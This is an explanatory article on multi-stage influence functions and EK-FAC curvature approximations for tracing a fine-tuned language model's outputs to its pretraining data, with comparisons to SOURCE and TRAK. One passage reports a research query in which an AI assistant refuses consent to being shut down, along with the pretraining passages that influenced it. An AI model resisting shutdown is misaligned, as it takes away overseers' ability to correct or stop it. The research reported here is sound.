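# Multi-stage influence functions with EK-FAC: tracing a fine-tuned language model's outputs to its pretraining data

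## How influence functions score training data, and how EK-FAC makes them computable

Multi-stage influence functions estimate which pretraining documents influenced a fine-tuned language model's answer. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed the method in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, a paper at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The method is a form of training data attribution, which estimates how much individual training examples contributed to a model's behaviour.

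Language models usually go through two rounds of training. In pretraining, a model starts with random parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. Both rounds lower a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct output a low probability. The gradient of the loss lists its slope with respect to each parameter, and each training step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

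Models pick up most of their knowledge in pretraining, so searching only the fine-tuning data would miss most of its sources. Earlier influence scores for large language models covered only one model and one training run. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) computed these single-stage scores for models of up to 52 billion parameters, using a matrix approximation called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). Bao and colleagues combine EK-FAC with a two-stage derivation that Hongge Chen and colleagues published in 2020. The single-stage score and EK-FAC make up nearly all of the resulting method.

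### The single-stage score

Leave-one-out retraining directly measures what a document contributed by deleting it, training the model again and comparing the two models. This takes one full training run per document. An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a model's output would change if one training example carried slightly more or less weight. Statisticians have used the idea since the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017) brought it into deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

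Their derivation starts from parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise $\bar{L}(\theta)$, the average loss over $N$ training examples. Now give one example, $z$, a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\left[\bar{L}(\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\right]$$

At a minimum the gradient of this whole expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$ shows how the best parameters move as the weight grows:

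$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction of parameter space. The chain rule then carries the shift in the parameters over to the query $q$, meaning the model output, together with its prompt, whose sources someone wants to find. With the sign turned round, the score is

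$$\mathcal{I}(z,q)=\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

A positive score means that the example helped. Giving it more weight would lower the loss on the query, and removing it would raise that loss by roughly the score divided by $N$. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign, so their helpful examples have negative scores. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the sign flips when the score describes removing an example instead of adding weight to it. Bao and colleagues leave out the minus sign.

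The training gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$ measures how sensitive the document's loss is to each parameter. A document that the model already predicts well has a small gradient and therefore little influence. The query gradient $\nabla L(q,\theta^*)$ measures the same sensitivity for the answer. If the two gradients involve different parameters, the score will tend to be small.

The inverse Hessian between the two gradients weights each direction by how freely the parameters can move along it. Koh and Liang describe it as the resistance of the other training points. The rest of the data holds the parameters in place where the loss curves steeply, but a single example can shift them a long way where it is nearly flat. If both gradients equal 1 in each of two directions, and the curvature is 100 in one and 0.5 in the other, the steep direction adds 0.01 to the score and the flat one adds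 2.

Leaving out the inverse Hessian can give wrong answers even in a very simple model. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored its training images against a test image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful and every 1 harmful. When they included it, many of the harmful images were 7s.

### Why the exact Hessian is unusable

For a model with $p$ parameters, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $Np^2+p^3$ operations. With a billion parameters, the Hessian has $10^{18}$ entries, too many to store. Koh and Liang avoided forming the full matrix by computing the product $H^{-1}\nabla L(q,\theta^*)$ iteratively. One of their methods, LiSSA, repeatedly refines an estimate of this product using small samples of the data. The product is computed once per query, and each document's score then requires only a dot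 product with that document's gradient. But LiSSA often takes thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and the whole process must be repeated for every new query.

The other obstacle is that the derivation assumes a loss with a single, bowl-shaped minimum and a model that has reached it. Neural networks have many equally good solutions, so in some directions the loss is flat and the Hessian has no inverse. Developers also stop training early, to save money or prevent overfitting, and the loss may still curve downwards in some directions when they do. The formula is then meaningless, because the parameters are not at a minimum from which to measure a response.

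The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a stand-in that never has negative curvature:

$$G=\mathbb{E}\left[J^\top H_y J\right]$$

$J$ measures how the model's outputs change with each parameter, and $H_y$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. For the standard language-modelling loss, that curvature is never negative, so the curvature of $G$ is never negative either. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) splits the Hessian into $G$ and a remainder that contains the curvature of the network itself. Dropping the remainder improves stability but discards some real information, and it discards the least when the model predicts its training data almost perfectly.

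$G$ can still be flat in places. Damping deals with this by adding a small constant $\lambda$ to every curvature value, which gives the score that people actually compute:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,q)\approx\nabla L(q)^\top\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Without damping, a direction with curvature 0.0001 would have its part of the score multiplied by 10,000. With $\lambda=0.01$, the factor is about 99. But if $\lambda$ is far larger than the curvature values, every direction gets nearly the same weight, and the ranking approaches that of the gradient dot product, which ignores curvature.

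### What the damped score approximates

After these changes, the score no longer estimates the result of leave-one-out retraining. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) measured the sources of this mismatch. Retraining normally starts from scratch and may settle on a different solution, while an influence function starts from the model's existing parameters. Damping penalizes moving away from those parameters. If training stopped early, retraining also mixes the effect of deleting the example with the effect of training for longer. These three differences dominated on every task tested. The error from treating a curved response as a straight line and solving only roughly for the inverse was much smaller.

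The damped score does approximate something well defined, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of parameters that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

where $\theta^s$ are the parameters at the end of training, converged or not. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, here a measure of how far the model's prediction on training example $i$ has moved from its original prediction. In plain terms, take the finished model and push it to fit $z$ a little better or worse, while holding its other predictions and its parameters close to where they were.

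To see which target the scores track, the team trained five image classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and deleted random training examples one at a time. The table gives the Pearson correlation (1 is perfect agreement) between the influence function's predicted change in test loss and the change under each procedure.

| Model | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
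|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions per model, no single entry in the retraining columns is very reliable, but the contrast with the last column is clear. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions remain useful for tasks that do not depend on exact retraining, such as finding mislabelled examples. For a language model, a high score is evidence that the finished model's answer is sensitive to a document, but it does not establish that a model trained without the document would have answered differently.

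### EK-FAC, step by step

The Gauss-Newton matrix is as large as the Hessian, so it still needs compressing. EK-FAC compresses it into a form that takes little compute to invert. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) introduced EK-FAC to speed up training, as a correction to an older approximation called K-FAC.

EK-FAC first keeps one block of $G$ for each weight matrix in the network and sets everything else to zero. This discards any interaction between parameters in different matrices, but it lets the method invert each block separately.

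A single block is still enormous. A weight matrix with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs has $MP$ weights, so its block has $MP$ rows and $MP$ columns; for a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 that comes to a trillion entries. But the gradient for any one weight is just the input entering it multiplied by the gradient at the output it feeds. Writing $a$ for the vector of inputs and $g$ for the vector of output gradients, K-FAC replaces an average of products with a product of averages:

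$$G_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top\otimes gg^\top\right]\approx\mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top\right]\otimes\mathbb{E}\left[gg^\top\right]=A\otimes S$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. $A$, the covariance of the inputs, is $M\times M$, and $S$, the covariance of the output gradients, is $P\times P$, so each has only a million entries in the example. The method estimates both by running the model over training text and computing the gradients for tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, because using the real next tokens would produce a less suitable matrix.

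Next comes an eigendecomposition of both factors, $A=Q_A\Lambda_AQ_A^\top$ and $S=Q_S\Lambda_SQ_S^\top$. The columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ are directions, and the eigenvalues in $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_S$ measure the curvature along them. K-FAC takes the curvature of each combined direction to be the product of two eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps the directions, throws those products away and measures the curvature afresh. In another pass over the data it projects each gradient $\mathcal{D}\theta$ onto the directions and averages the squares:

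$$\Lambda_{ii}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left((Q_A\otimes Q_S)^\top\mathcal{D}\theta\right)_i^2\right]$$

There are $MP$ of these values, one per weight, which is affordable.

A layer with a single weight illustrates the correction. Suppose its squared input and squared output gradient are both 1 on half of the examples and both 9 on the other half. Each averages 5, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as $5\times5=25$. The true average of the product is $(1\times1+9\times9)/2=41$, which EK-FAC measures directly. K-FAC's estimate is too low because it treats the two quantities as independent when they rise and fall together. Since the score divides by curvature, K-FAC would overstate influence along this direction by 64 per cent.

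The inversion is then simple. Arrange the part of the query gradient that belongs to this layer as a $P\times M$ matrix $V$, and arrange the refitted values in the same shape:

$$(G_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1}v\approx\mathrm{vec}\left(Q_S\left[(Q_S^\top VQ_A)\oslash(\Lambda+\lambda)\right]Q_A^\top\right)$$

The formula rotates the gradient into the new directions, divides each entry by its own curvature plus the damping ($\oslash$ is elementwise division), and rotates the result back. The compute-intensive fitting happens once per model, so each further query needs only a few matrix multiplications.

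George and colleagues prove that the refitted values minimize the total squared error for the given directions, so by this measure EK-FAC is always at least as close to $G$ as K-FAC is. They add in a footnote that a better approximation of $G$ does not guarantee a better approximation of its inverse, which the score uses. EK-FAC also keeps K-FAC's directions, so rescaling cannot recover any interactions in the true block that do not split into an input part and an output part.

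The evidence is mixed on whether EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction improves attribution in practice. Hong and colleagues tested each layer of approximation on small networks trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits. More faithful curvature gave better influence scores throughout, and K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues caused most of the error. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear gain from the correction in GPT-2-type language models and used plain K-FAC for their main experiments. These results do not directly contradict each other, because Sindlinger and colleagues used compressed gradients and judged success by whether the scores picked out training sentences with a chosen property. Neither study establishes whether the correction helps with full-size gradients in a large language model.

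### EK-FAC on large language models

Grosse and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and contain most of a transformer's parameters. Text requires one adjustment to the algorithm, because the gradient for a weight is a sum over all the tokens in a passage, and those tokens are not independent. The team fitted $A$ and $S$ as though the tokens were independent, then refitted the eigenvalues with the exact summed gradients. They set the damping for each layer to a tenth of that layer's average eigenvalue.

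Retraining such models to check the scores would have taken far too much computation, so the team compared the scores with the proximal Bregman response. On small regression and image models, and on the 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC matched the response about as well as LiSSA did and ran orders of magnitude faster over several queries. Both beat the gradient dot product, whose top documents for the language model had no noticeable relation to the query. This is good evidence that EK-FAC computes the damped score accurately. The team acknowledges that the comparisons don't show how well the response captures what happens in training, and expects the method to miss abrupt changes such as the formation of a complex circuit inside the network.

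Even with efficient inversion, scoring the entire pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining did, because it requires a gradient for every passage. The team therefore tried computing influence only for a candidate set of the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. They warn that this biases the results, since it leaves out cases in which a model generalises between texts with few words in common. Their alternative was to scan at least 10 million unfiltered passages, still only a fraction of the corpus, using each training gradient for many queries at once and storing the query gradients in compressed form.

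The passages the scans found depended heavily on the model's size. One query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top passages only shared words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another query was an arithmetic problem about a girl selling clips to her friends. The smallest model's example was a legal text about clips in a lift accident, while the largest model's was a worked calculation of the average number of friends in a group. English passages had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish translations of a query in the smallest model, but their influence increased with model size.

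Influence was spread over many documents, which argues against the idea that typical answers are copies of a few memorised texts. A score of 1 would mean that one more copy of a passage multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. In the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage reached 1 for the eight queries the team plotted. Still, the top 1 per cent of passages accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of all positive influence in the 22-billion-parameter model.

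A passage scored as influential only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When the order was reversed, its influence fell to nearly zero.

The individual examples warrant some caution because they are mostly the highest-scoring passages left after filtering. The team excluded passages whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens because these often looked irrelevant, though it could not tell whether they were errors of the algorithm or real effects.

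Many of the queries, including the one about shutdown, came from conversations with a fine-tuned assistant, but Grosse and colleagues computed every score on pretrained models smaller than the one behind the assistant. They state that their results concern how the model became able to give a response before fine-tuning, not why the fine-tuned assistant gave that response instead of another. They called extending influence functions to pretraining and fine-tuning combined an important direction for further work.

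## Extending the score from a fine-tuned model back to pretraining data

The simplest way to extend the score would be to compute it on the fine-tuned model alone, treating a pretraining document as if it were one of that model's own training examples. Let $\theta_{pt}$ be the parameters after pretraining and $\theta_{ft}$ the parameters after fine-tuning. Bao and colleagues begin with this naive score:

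$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{naive}}(z,q)=\nabla L_{ft}(q,\theta_{ft})^\top\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L_{pt}(z,\theta_{ft})$$

$L_{pt}$ and $L_{ft}$ are the losses of the two stages, and the curvature $G$ also comes from the fine-tuned model.

The formula works as long as the fine-tuned model can still compute a pretraining loss for the document. An assistant fine-tuned on questions and answers can, because it still predicts tokens from the same vocabulary. But if developers replace the output layer with one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the new model gives no probabilities for tokens. The document then has no pretraining loss, and therefore no gradient or score.

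Even where the naive score exists, it estimates the effect of training the finished model a little on the document now, not the document's role in pretraining. Pretraining used the document earlier, at different parameter values, and fine-tuning may have overwritten part of its effect. Pooling the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets and treating them as a single training run doesn't solve this. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that the pooled score assumes the final parameters are optimal for both datasets, but models often get worse on their first dataset as they train on a second.

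### The two cases in the 2020 derivation

To account for the order of training, a score has to measure how a change in the pretraining data carries through both stages. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) derives such a score. It divides the network into parameters $W$ shared by both stages, an output part used only in pretraining, and a new output part $\Theta$ used only in fine-tuning. The derivation covers two ways of fine-tuning.

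In the first, developers freeze $W$ and train only $\Theta$. Extra weight $\epsilon$ on a pretraining example shifts $W$ in the way that the single-stage derivation predicts. Fine-tuning then starts from slightly different shared parameters, so it settles on a slightly different $\Theta$. The loss on the query changes through both routes:

$$\frac{dL_{ft}(q)}{d\epsilon}=\left[\nabla_W L_{ft}(q)^\top-\nabla_\Theta L_{ft}(q)^\top H_{\Theta\Theta}^{-1}H_{\Theta W}\right]\frac{dW}{d\epsilon}$$

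$H_{\Theta\Theta}$ is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss in the new output part $\Theta$, and $H_{\Theta W}$ measures how the loss's slope in $\Theta$ changes when $W$ moves. In a network with one parameter of each kind, suppose the extra weight raises $W$ by 0.1, and the query loss has slope 2 in $W$ and 3 in $\Theta$. The direct effect is to raise the query loss by 0.2. If $H_{\Theta\Theta}=4$ and $H_{\Theta W}=2$, fine-tuning lowers $\Theta$ by 0.05, which reduces the query loss by 0.15. The total increase is 0.05, a quarter of the direct effect.

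Chen and colleagues used the frozen case to examine how the relation between the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks affects the scores. They pretrained a small image classifier to tell birds from frogs, then trained a new output layer for each of two tasks. The average size of a pretraining image's score was 0.055 when the new task was also birds against frogs, and 0.025 when it was cars against deer. Lower scores are expected for a less related task, but this result comes from a single pair of tasks.

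The largest model in *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (2020) was ELMo, a language model with 93.6 million parameters, combined with a classifier of political tweets. The paper scored 1,000 random sentences from the 30 million in the pretraining data, at 0.94 seconds each. For a tweet about Jeb Bush's tax cuts in Florida, the sentence with the largest score was about Gordon Brown's advice on handing over security control in five provinces. The connection is hard to see, but the sample may not have included a more closely related sentence. One NeurIPS reviewer asked how the method would scale to larger datasets or harder transfer tasks.

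The second case is the usual one for language models: fine-tuning updates $W$ as well. This creates a difficulty, because the pretrained parameters are now only a starting point. If the fine-tuning loss had a single bowl-shaped minimum, training would reach it from any start, and no pretraining document would have any influence on the result. In practice the loss has many minima and fine-tuning tends to stop at one near where it began. Chen and colleagues represent this by adding a proximity term, a penalty on the distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained parameters:

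$$\min_{W,\Theta}\;\bar{L}_{ft}(W,\Theta)+\alpha\lVert W-W_{pt}\rVert^2$$

The proximity term exists only for the derivation, where it makes the fine-tuned parameters a differentiable function of the pretrained ones. Developers don't need to have used it in training. Whoever computes the scores chooses $\alpha$, a small constant that Chen and colleagues set to 0.01.

In this setting they also tripled both the fine-tuning examples and the training steps. The average size of the pretraining scores fell from 0.22 to 0.15, as would be expected if longer fine-tuning replaces more of what the model learned in pretraining. In their removal experiments, the scores correlated moderately with actual changes in loss, but only on small image models.

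### Deriving the multi-stage score

Bao and colleagues adopt this second case and use EK-FAC to approximate the curvature in both stages. The derivation in their appendix has inconsistent signs and factors of two, but the formula follows from two conditions, one for each stage of training.

Here all the parameters are shared, and the proximity term carries a factor of one half, which keeps stray twos out of the result. Give the pretraining document $z$ an extra weight $\epsilon$. Setting the gradient of the weighted pretraining loss to zero and differentiating gives the same response as in the single-stage derivation:

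$$\frac{d\theta_{pt}}{d\epsilon}=-H_{pt}^{-1}\nabla L_{pt}(z,\theta_{pt})$$

Fine-tuning then minimises $\bar{L}_{ft}(\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{pt}\rVert^2$. At its minimum the gradient is again zero:

$$\nabla\bar{L}_{ft}(\theta_{ft})+\alpha(\theta_{ft}-\theta_{pt})=0$$

The document does not appear in this condition. It acts only by moving $\theta_{pt}$, to which the penalty ties the fine-tuned parameters. Differentiating again, and collecting the terms in $d\theta_{ft}/d\epsilon$, gives

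$$\frac{d\theta_{ft}}{d\epsilon}=\alpha\,(H_{ft}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,\frac{d\theta_{pt}}{d\epsilon}$$

The last step multiplies by the query gradient and turns the sign round, so that a positive score again means a helpful document:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{multi}}(z,q)=\alpha\,\nabla L_{ft}(q,\theta_{ft})^\top\,(H_{ft}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{pt}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{pt}(z,\theta_{pt})$$

The document's gradient now comes from the pretrained model, which still has its original output layer, and the query's gradient comes from the fine-tuned model. Each model computes only the loss it was trained on, so the score can still be computed when fine-tuning replaces the output layer, as long as it uses only the layers the two models share.

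The factor $\alpha(H_{ft}+\alpha I)^{-1}$ determines how much of a pretraining effect survives fine-tuning. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $h$, the surviving share is $\alpha/(h+\alpha)$. Bao and colleagues use $\alpha=0.0001$. Where the curvature is 1, the effect shrinks about 10,000-fold, because the fine-tuning data fix the parameters in that direction almost regardless of where they started. Half the effect survives at a curvature of 0.0001, and all of it survives at 0, where the fine-tuning data do not constrain the parameters.

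The ranking therefore favours documents that moved the model in directions that fine-tuning left unchanged and that still matter to the query. The strength of this effect depends on $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is much larger than every curvature value, the factor is close to 1 in all directions, and fine-tuning affects the ranking almost only through the query gradient. If $\alpha$ is very small, only the flattest directions count.

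If there is no fine-tuning loss, $H_{ft}$ is zero and the penalty alone keeps the parameters at $\theta_{pt}$. The factor becomes $\alpha(\alpha I)^{-1}=I$, and the score reduces to the single-stage score from the previous section.

Bao and colleagues drop the $\alpha$ at the front of the formula. Because it multiplies every score by the same constant, dropping it leaves the rankings unchanged. It does change the size of the scores, by a factor of 10,000 at the value of $\alpha$ they use, so the magnitudes are not directly comparable with those of single-stage scores. The $\alpha$ inside the inverse has to stay because changing it can reorder the documents.

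### Does fine-tuning stay close enough?

The derivation assumes that the fine-tuned model is close to the pretrained one. Bao and colleagues checked this on two public pairs of models. BLOOMZ-560m is the multilingual model BLOOM-560m fine-tuned to follow instructions, and dolly-v2-3b is an instruction-following version of Pythia-2.8b. The last column is $\alpha/2$ times the squared distance, the amount the proximity term would add to the fine-tuning loss.

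| Pretrained model | Fine-tuned model | Squared distance between parameters | Added loss at $\alpha=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560m | BLOOMZ-560m | 368.7 | 0.0184 |
| Pythia-2.8b | dolly-v2-3b | 94.5 | 0.0047 |

The shift was at most 8 per cent of the norm (overall size) of the weights, which supports the view that fine-tuning moves the model only a short distance from its pretrained state. The small added losses are weaker evidence, because they are small partly due to the choice of a small $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$, the same move from BLOOM to BLOOMZ would add 184 to the loss. Chen and colleagues' value of 0.01 corresponds to 0.02 when the penalty is written with a factor of one half, as it is here, and that is 200 times the value used here.

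A short distance also doesn't establish that the fine-tuned parameters are at the minimum the derivation assumes. At that minimum, the fine-tuning loss would still decrease in the direction away from the pretrained model, with a gradient exactly large enough to balance the penalty's gradient. For BLOOMZ, the required gradient has a length of about 0.002. Developers fine-tune real models without this penalty and choose when to stop.

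The check also does not test the derivative itself. Even when the pretrained and fine-tuned models are close together, a small change in the pretrained model can change the fine-tuned model very differently from what $\alpha(H_{ft}+\alpha I)^{-1}$ predicts. Testing the derivative would require altering the pretraining data, repeating both stages of training and comparing the outcome with the scores.

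### Computing the score

The computation uses the Gauss-Newton matrix instead of the Hessian in both stages, with damping to make the pretraining matrix invertible. In the fine-tuning matrix, $\alpha$ already takes the place of the damping constant. The procedure has four steps.

1. Fit the EK-FAC factors of the pretrained model, using pretraining data.
2. Fit a second set of factors for the fine-tuned model, using fine-tuning data.
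3. Convert the query and the pretraining documents into sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The query's nearest neighbours become the candidate set.
4. For each candidate, compute the document's gradient on the pretrained model and the query's gradient on the fine-tuned model. Multiply each by the inverse curvature of its own model, and take the inner product of the two results.

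The two models cannot share EK-FAC factors because each has its own eigenvectors. In the last step, one could also apply both inverses to the query gradient and save the result, as Chen and colleagues do. To score a document, one then needs only its raw gradient. This gives the same score and changes only which intermediate results one can reuse.

Chen and colleagues' formula inverts the curvature of the shared and task-specific parameters together. EK-FAC simplifies this by setting all interactions between layers to zero, so each shared layer contributes its own term, and a layer that exists in only one of the models drops out of the formula.

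The factors describe linear layers, in which a weight matrix multiplies a vector of inputs. The computation therefore leaves out the embedding layer, which looks up a vector for each token, and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Including the output layer is also impractical because its factor $S$ would need a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The score omits any influence through the parameters of these layers.

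The candidate set imposes a more serious limit. Scoring the whole corpus would take too much compute, so some shortlist is necessary. Embeddings have an advantage over the shared-word filter that Grosse and colleagues tried, because they can match a question with a passage that states the answer in different words. But they still select documents that resemble the query, and an influential document may not. A page of code, for example, may teach a pattern of reasoning that the model later uses in prose. If that page is not among the query's nearest neighbours, the influence function never scores it, however large its effect was.

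### Following the training steps instead

The proximity term stands in for the actual training, which took a certain number of gradient steps at a certain learning rate from a known starting point. Bae, Lin and colleagues model those steps more directly with SOURCE (segmented stationary unrolling for counterfactual estimation).

Unrolling means differentiating through the training run one step at a time. If the parameters shift slightly before a step, the step multiplies that shift by $I-\eta H$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H$ is the Hessian of the loss at that step. Multiplying these matrices over all the later steps gives the effect of an early document on the final model, even if training has not reached a minimum. But an exact calculation requires storing the parameters at every step. The largest model for which the team knew of such a calculation had 300,000 parameters.

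SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. Pretraining can be one segment and fine-tuning another. Over $K$ steps of fine-tuning, the long product then collapses into a single matrix:

$$(I-\eta H_{ft})^K\approx\exp(-\eta K H_{ft})$$

This matrix has the same role as $\alpha(H_{ft}+\alpha I)^{-1}$ in the multi-stage score. Both are close to 1 in flat directions, where pretraining effects survive, and close to 0 in steep ones, but the exponential falls faster as curvature increases. Bae, Lin and colleagues show that a damped inverse behaves much like their unrolled formula when the damping equals $1/(\eta K)$. Setting $\alpha$ to the same value gives 0.1 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps. In a direction of curvature 1, the proximity formula then preserves 9 per cent of a pretraining effect, while the exponential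 preserves 0.005 per cent. SOURCE also derives the strength of forgetting from the length and learning rate of the fine-tuning run, whereas the proximity term uses a constant that someone has to choose.

The team tested SOURCE by retraining models through both stages. In one test, they trained a small network first on images of handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. In the other, they trained first on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then on paintings. In both, the task was to attribute the final model's predictions on second-stage images to the first-stage training data.

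To obtain the correct answers, the researchers trained 20 models on each of 100 random subsets containing half the training data. They then measured how well the summed scores of the images in a subset predicted the behaviour of the models trained on it. SOURCE did better than ordinary EK-FAC influence functions and TRAK, a method that compresses gradients by random projection. Across these tests and two others with undertrained models, SOURCE applied to a single training run usually did better than the other methods averaged over ten runs.

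This is direct evidence that accounting for the stages improves predictions of retraining results, at least for small image models that perform the same task in both stages. The team ran the influence functions and TRAK on the pooled data because those methods could not separate the stages. The test did not include Chen and colleagues' formula, so it does not show whether SOURCE is better than the multi-stage score.

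SOURCE also needs checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The standard version fits EK-FAC factors and computes training gradients for each checkpoint, so with the six generally used in the experiments, it takes about six times as much compute as an influence function on the final model. A variant that uses less compute averages the parameters within each segment and needs only one fit per segment, but it was generally less accurate.

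Bao and colleagues did not compare their method with SOURCE because it had no public implementation. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) has since presented an open-source library for data attribution that includes SOURCE. According to the library's documentation page, *SOURCE (Approximate Unrolling)*, the method is somewhat more accurate than influence functions computed on a single checkpoint. The page also links to an example that runs SOURCE on Pythia, the model family from which dolly-v2-3b comes.

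## Cost and accuracy compared with TRAK and other estimators

The multi-stage score requires fitting EK-FAC factors for both models, which takes a lot of computation but is done only once. The eigendecompositions are especially slow for wide layers, because the computation grows with the cube of the width. Each query then takes less computation, mainly to calculate gradients for the query and its candidate documents and to apply the inverse curvature.

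### Storage and computation in Pythia-2.8b

For a weight matrix with $d$ inputs and $p$ outputs, EK-FAC stores two matrices of eigenvectors and one refitted eigenvalue per weight, a total of $d^2+p^2+dp$ numbers. Pythia-2.8b, the pretrained model behind dolly-v2-3b, has 32 layers, a hidden size of 2,560 and an MLP width of 10,240. The table shows the storage for one of its MLP matrices.

| Item | Dimensions | Numbers stored (millions) |
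|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2,560 × 10,240 | 26.2 |
| Eigenvectors, hidden side | 2,560 × 2,560 | 6.6 |
| Eigenvectors, MLP side | 10,240 × 10,240 | 104.9 |
| Refitted eigenvalues | 2,560 × 10,240 | 26.2 |
| All factors | | 137.6 |

The factors for an MLP matrix take up 5.25 times as much space as its weights, and those for a square attention matrix take up 3 times as much. Each layer has two MLP matrices and the equivalent of four square attention matrices, so the factors for the whole model come to 11.3 billion numbers, or about 45 GB at four bytes each. A second set for dolly-v2-3b doubles that to about 91 GB. Bao and colleagues keep the factors on disk and load them when needed. Their machine had two Nvidia A800 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and only the work on dolly-v2-3b required both.

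The ratio of 3 is calculated by treating each attention matrix as one square block, but the team's code fits separate factors for the input weights of each attention head. In Pythia-2.8b, each head's block has 2,560 inputs and 80 outputs. If every head stored its own input eigenvectors, the factors would take 33 times as much space as the weights. Since all the heads in a layer receive the same input, they could share one copy of these eigenvectors, which would bring the ratio below 3.

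Applying the inverse curvature to one gradient means rotating it into the eigenvector basis and back, which takes $2dp(d+p)$ multiplications. For the MLP matrix above, that is 671 billion, about 17 times as many as computing the gradient for a 512-token document. The final inner product takes only 26 million. Bao and colleagues describe applying the pretrained model's inverse to every candidate gradient, so 500 candidates require 500 applications, although the results can be reused for later queries. Applying both inverses to the query gradient instead requires only two applications per query.

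### How TRAK works

TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids large curvature matrices by compressing the gradients. It treats the trained model's output as a linear function of the parameters, so each example's gradient serves as its features in a regression.

1. Take the gradient of the log-odds of the correct output, $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. For text, Bao and colleagues add up the log-odds of all the tokens.
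2. Multiply the gradient by a random matrix to shorten it to $K$ numbers, written $\phi(z)$. Random projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients.
3. Stack the shortened training gradients into a matrix $\Phi$ and compute

$$\phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Q$$

4. Repeat this for several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average the results.

The formula in step 3 gives one score per training example. The matrix $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$, which has only $K$ rows and columns, comes from ordinary least-squares regression. Like the inverse curvature, it reduces the weight of directions that many training gradients share. $Q$ is a diagonal matrix that multiplies each training example's score by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct output. This converts the example's log-odds gradient back into the gradient of the usual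 loss. If $p$ is 0.99, the score is multiplied by 0.01.

Park and colleagues designed TRAK to predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. Their test, the linear datamodeling score, correlates the sum of each subset's attribution scores with the outputs of the models trained on that subset. Bae, Lin and colleagues used the same test for SOURCE.

### The Penn Treebank comparison

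To compare estimators, Bao and colleagues trained a small transformer on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The analysed layers had about 1.6 million parameters, three quarters of them in the MLP layers. They used ten test passages as queries and scored 500 training passages for each.

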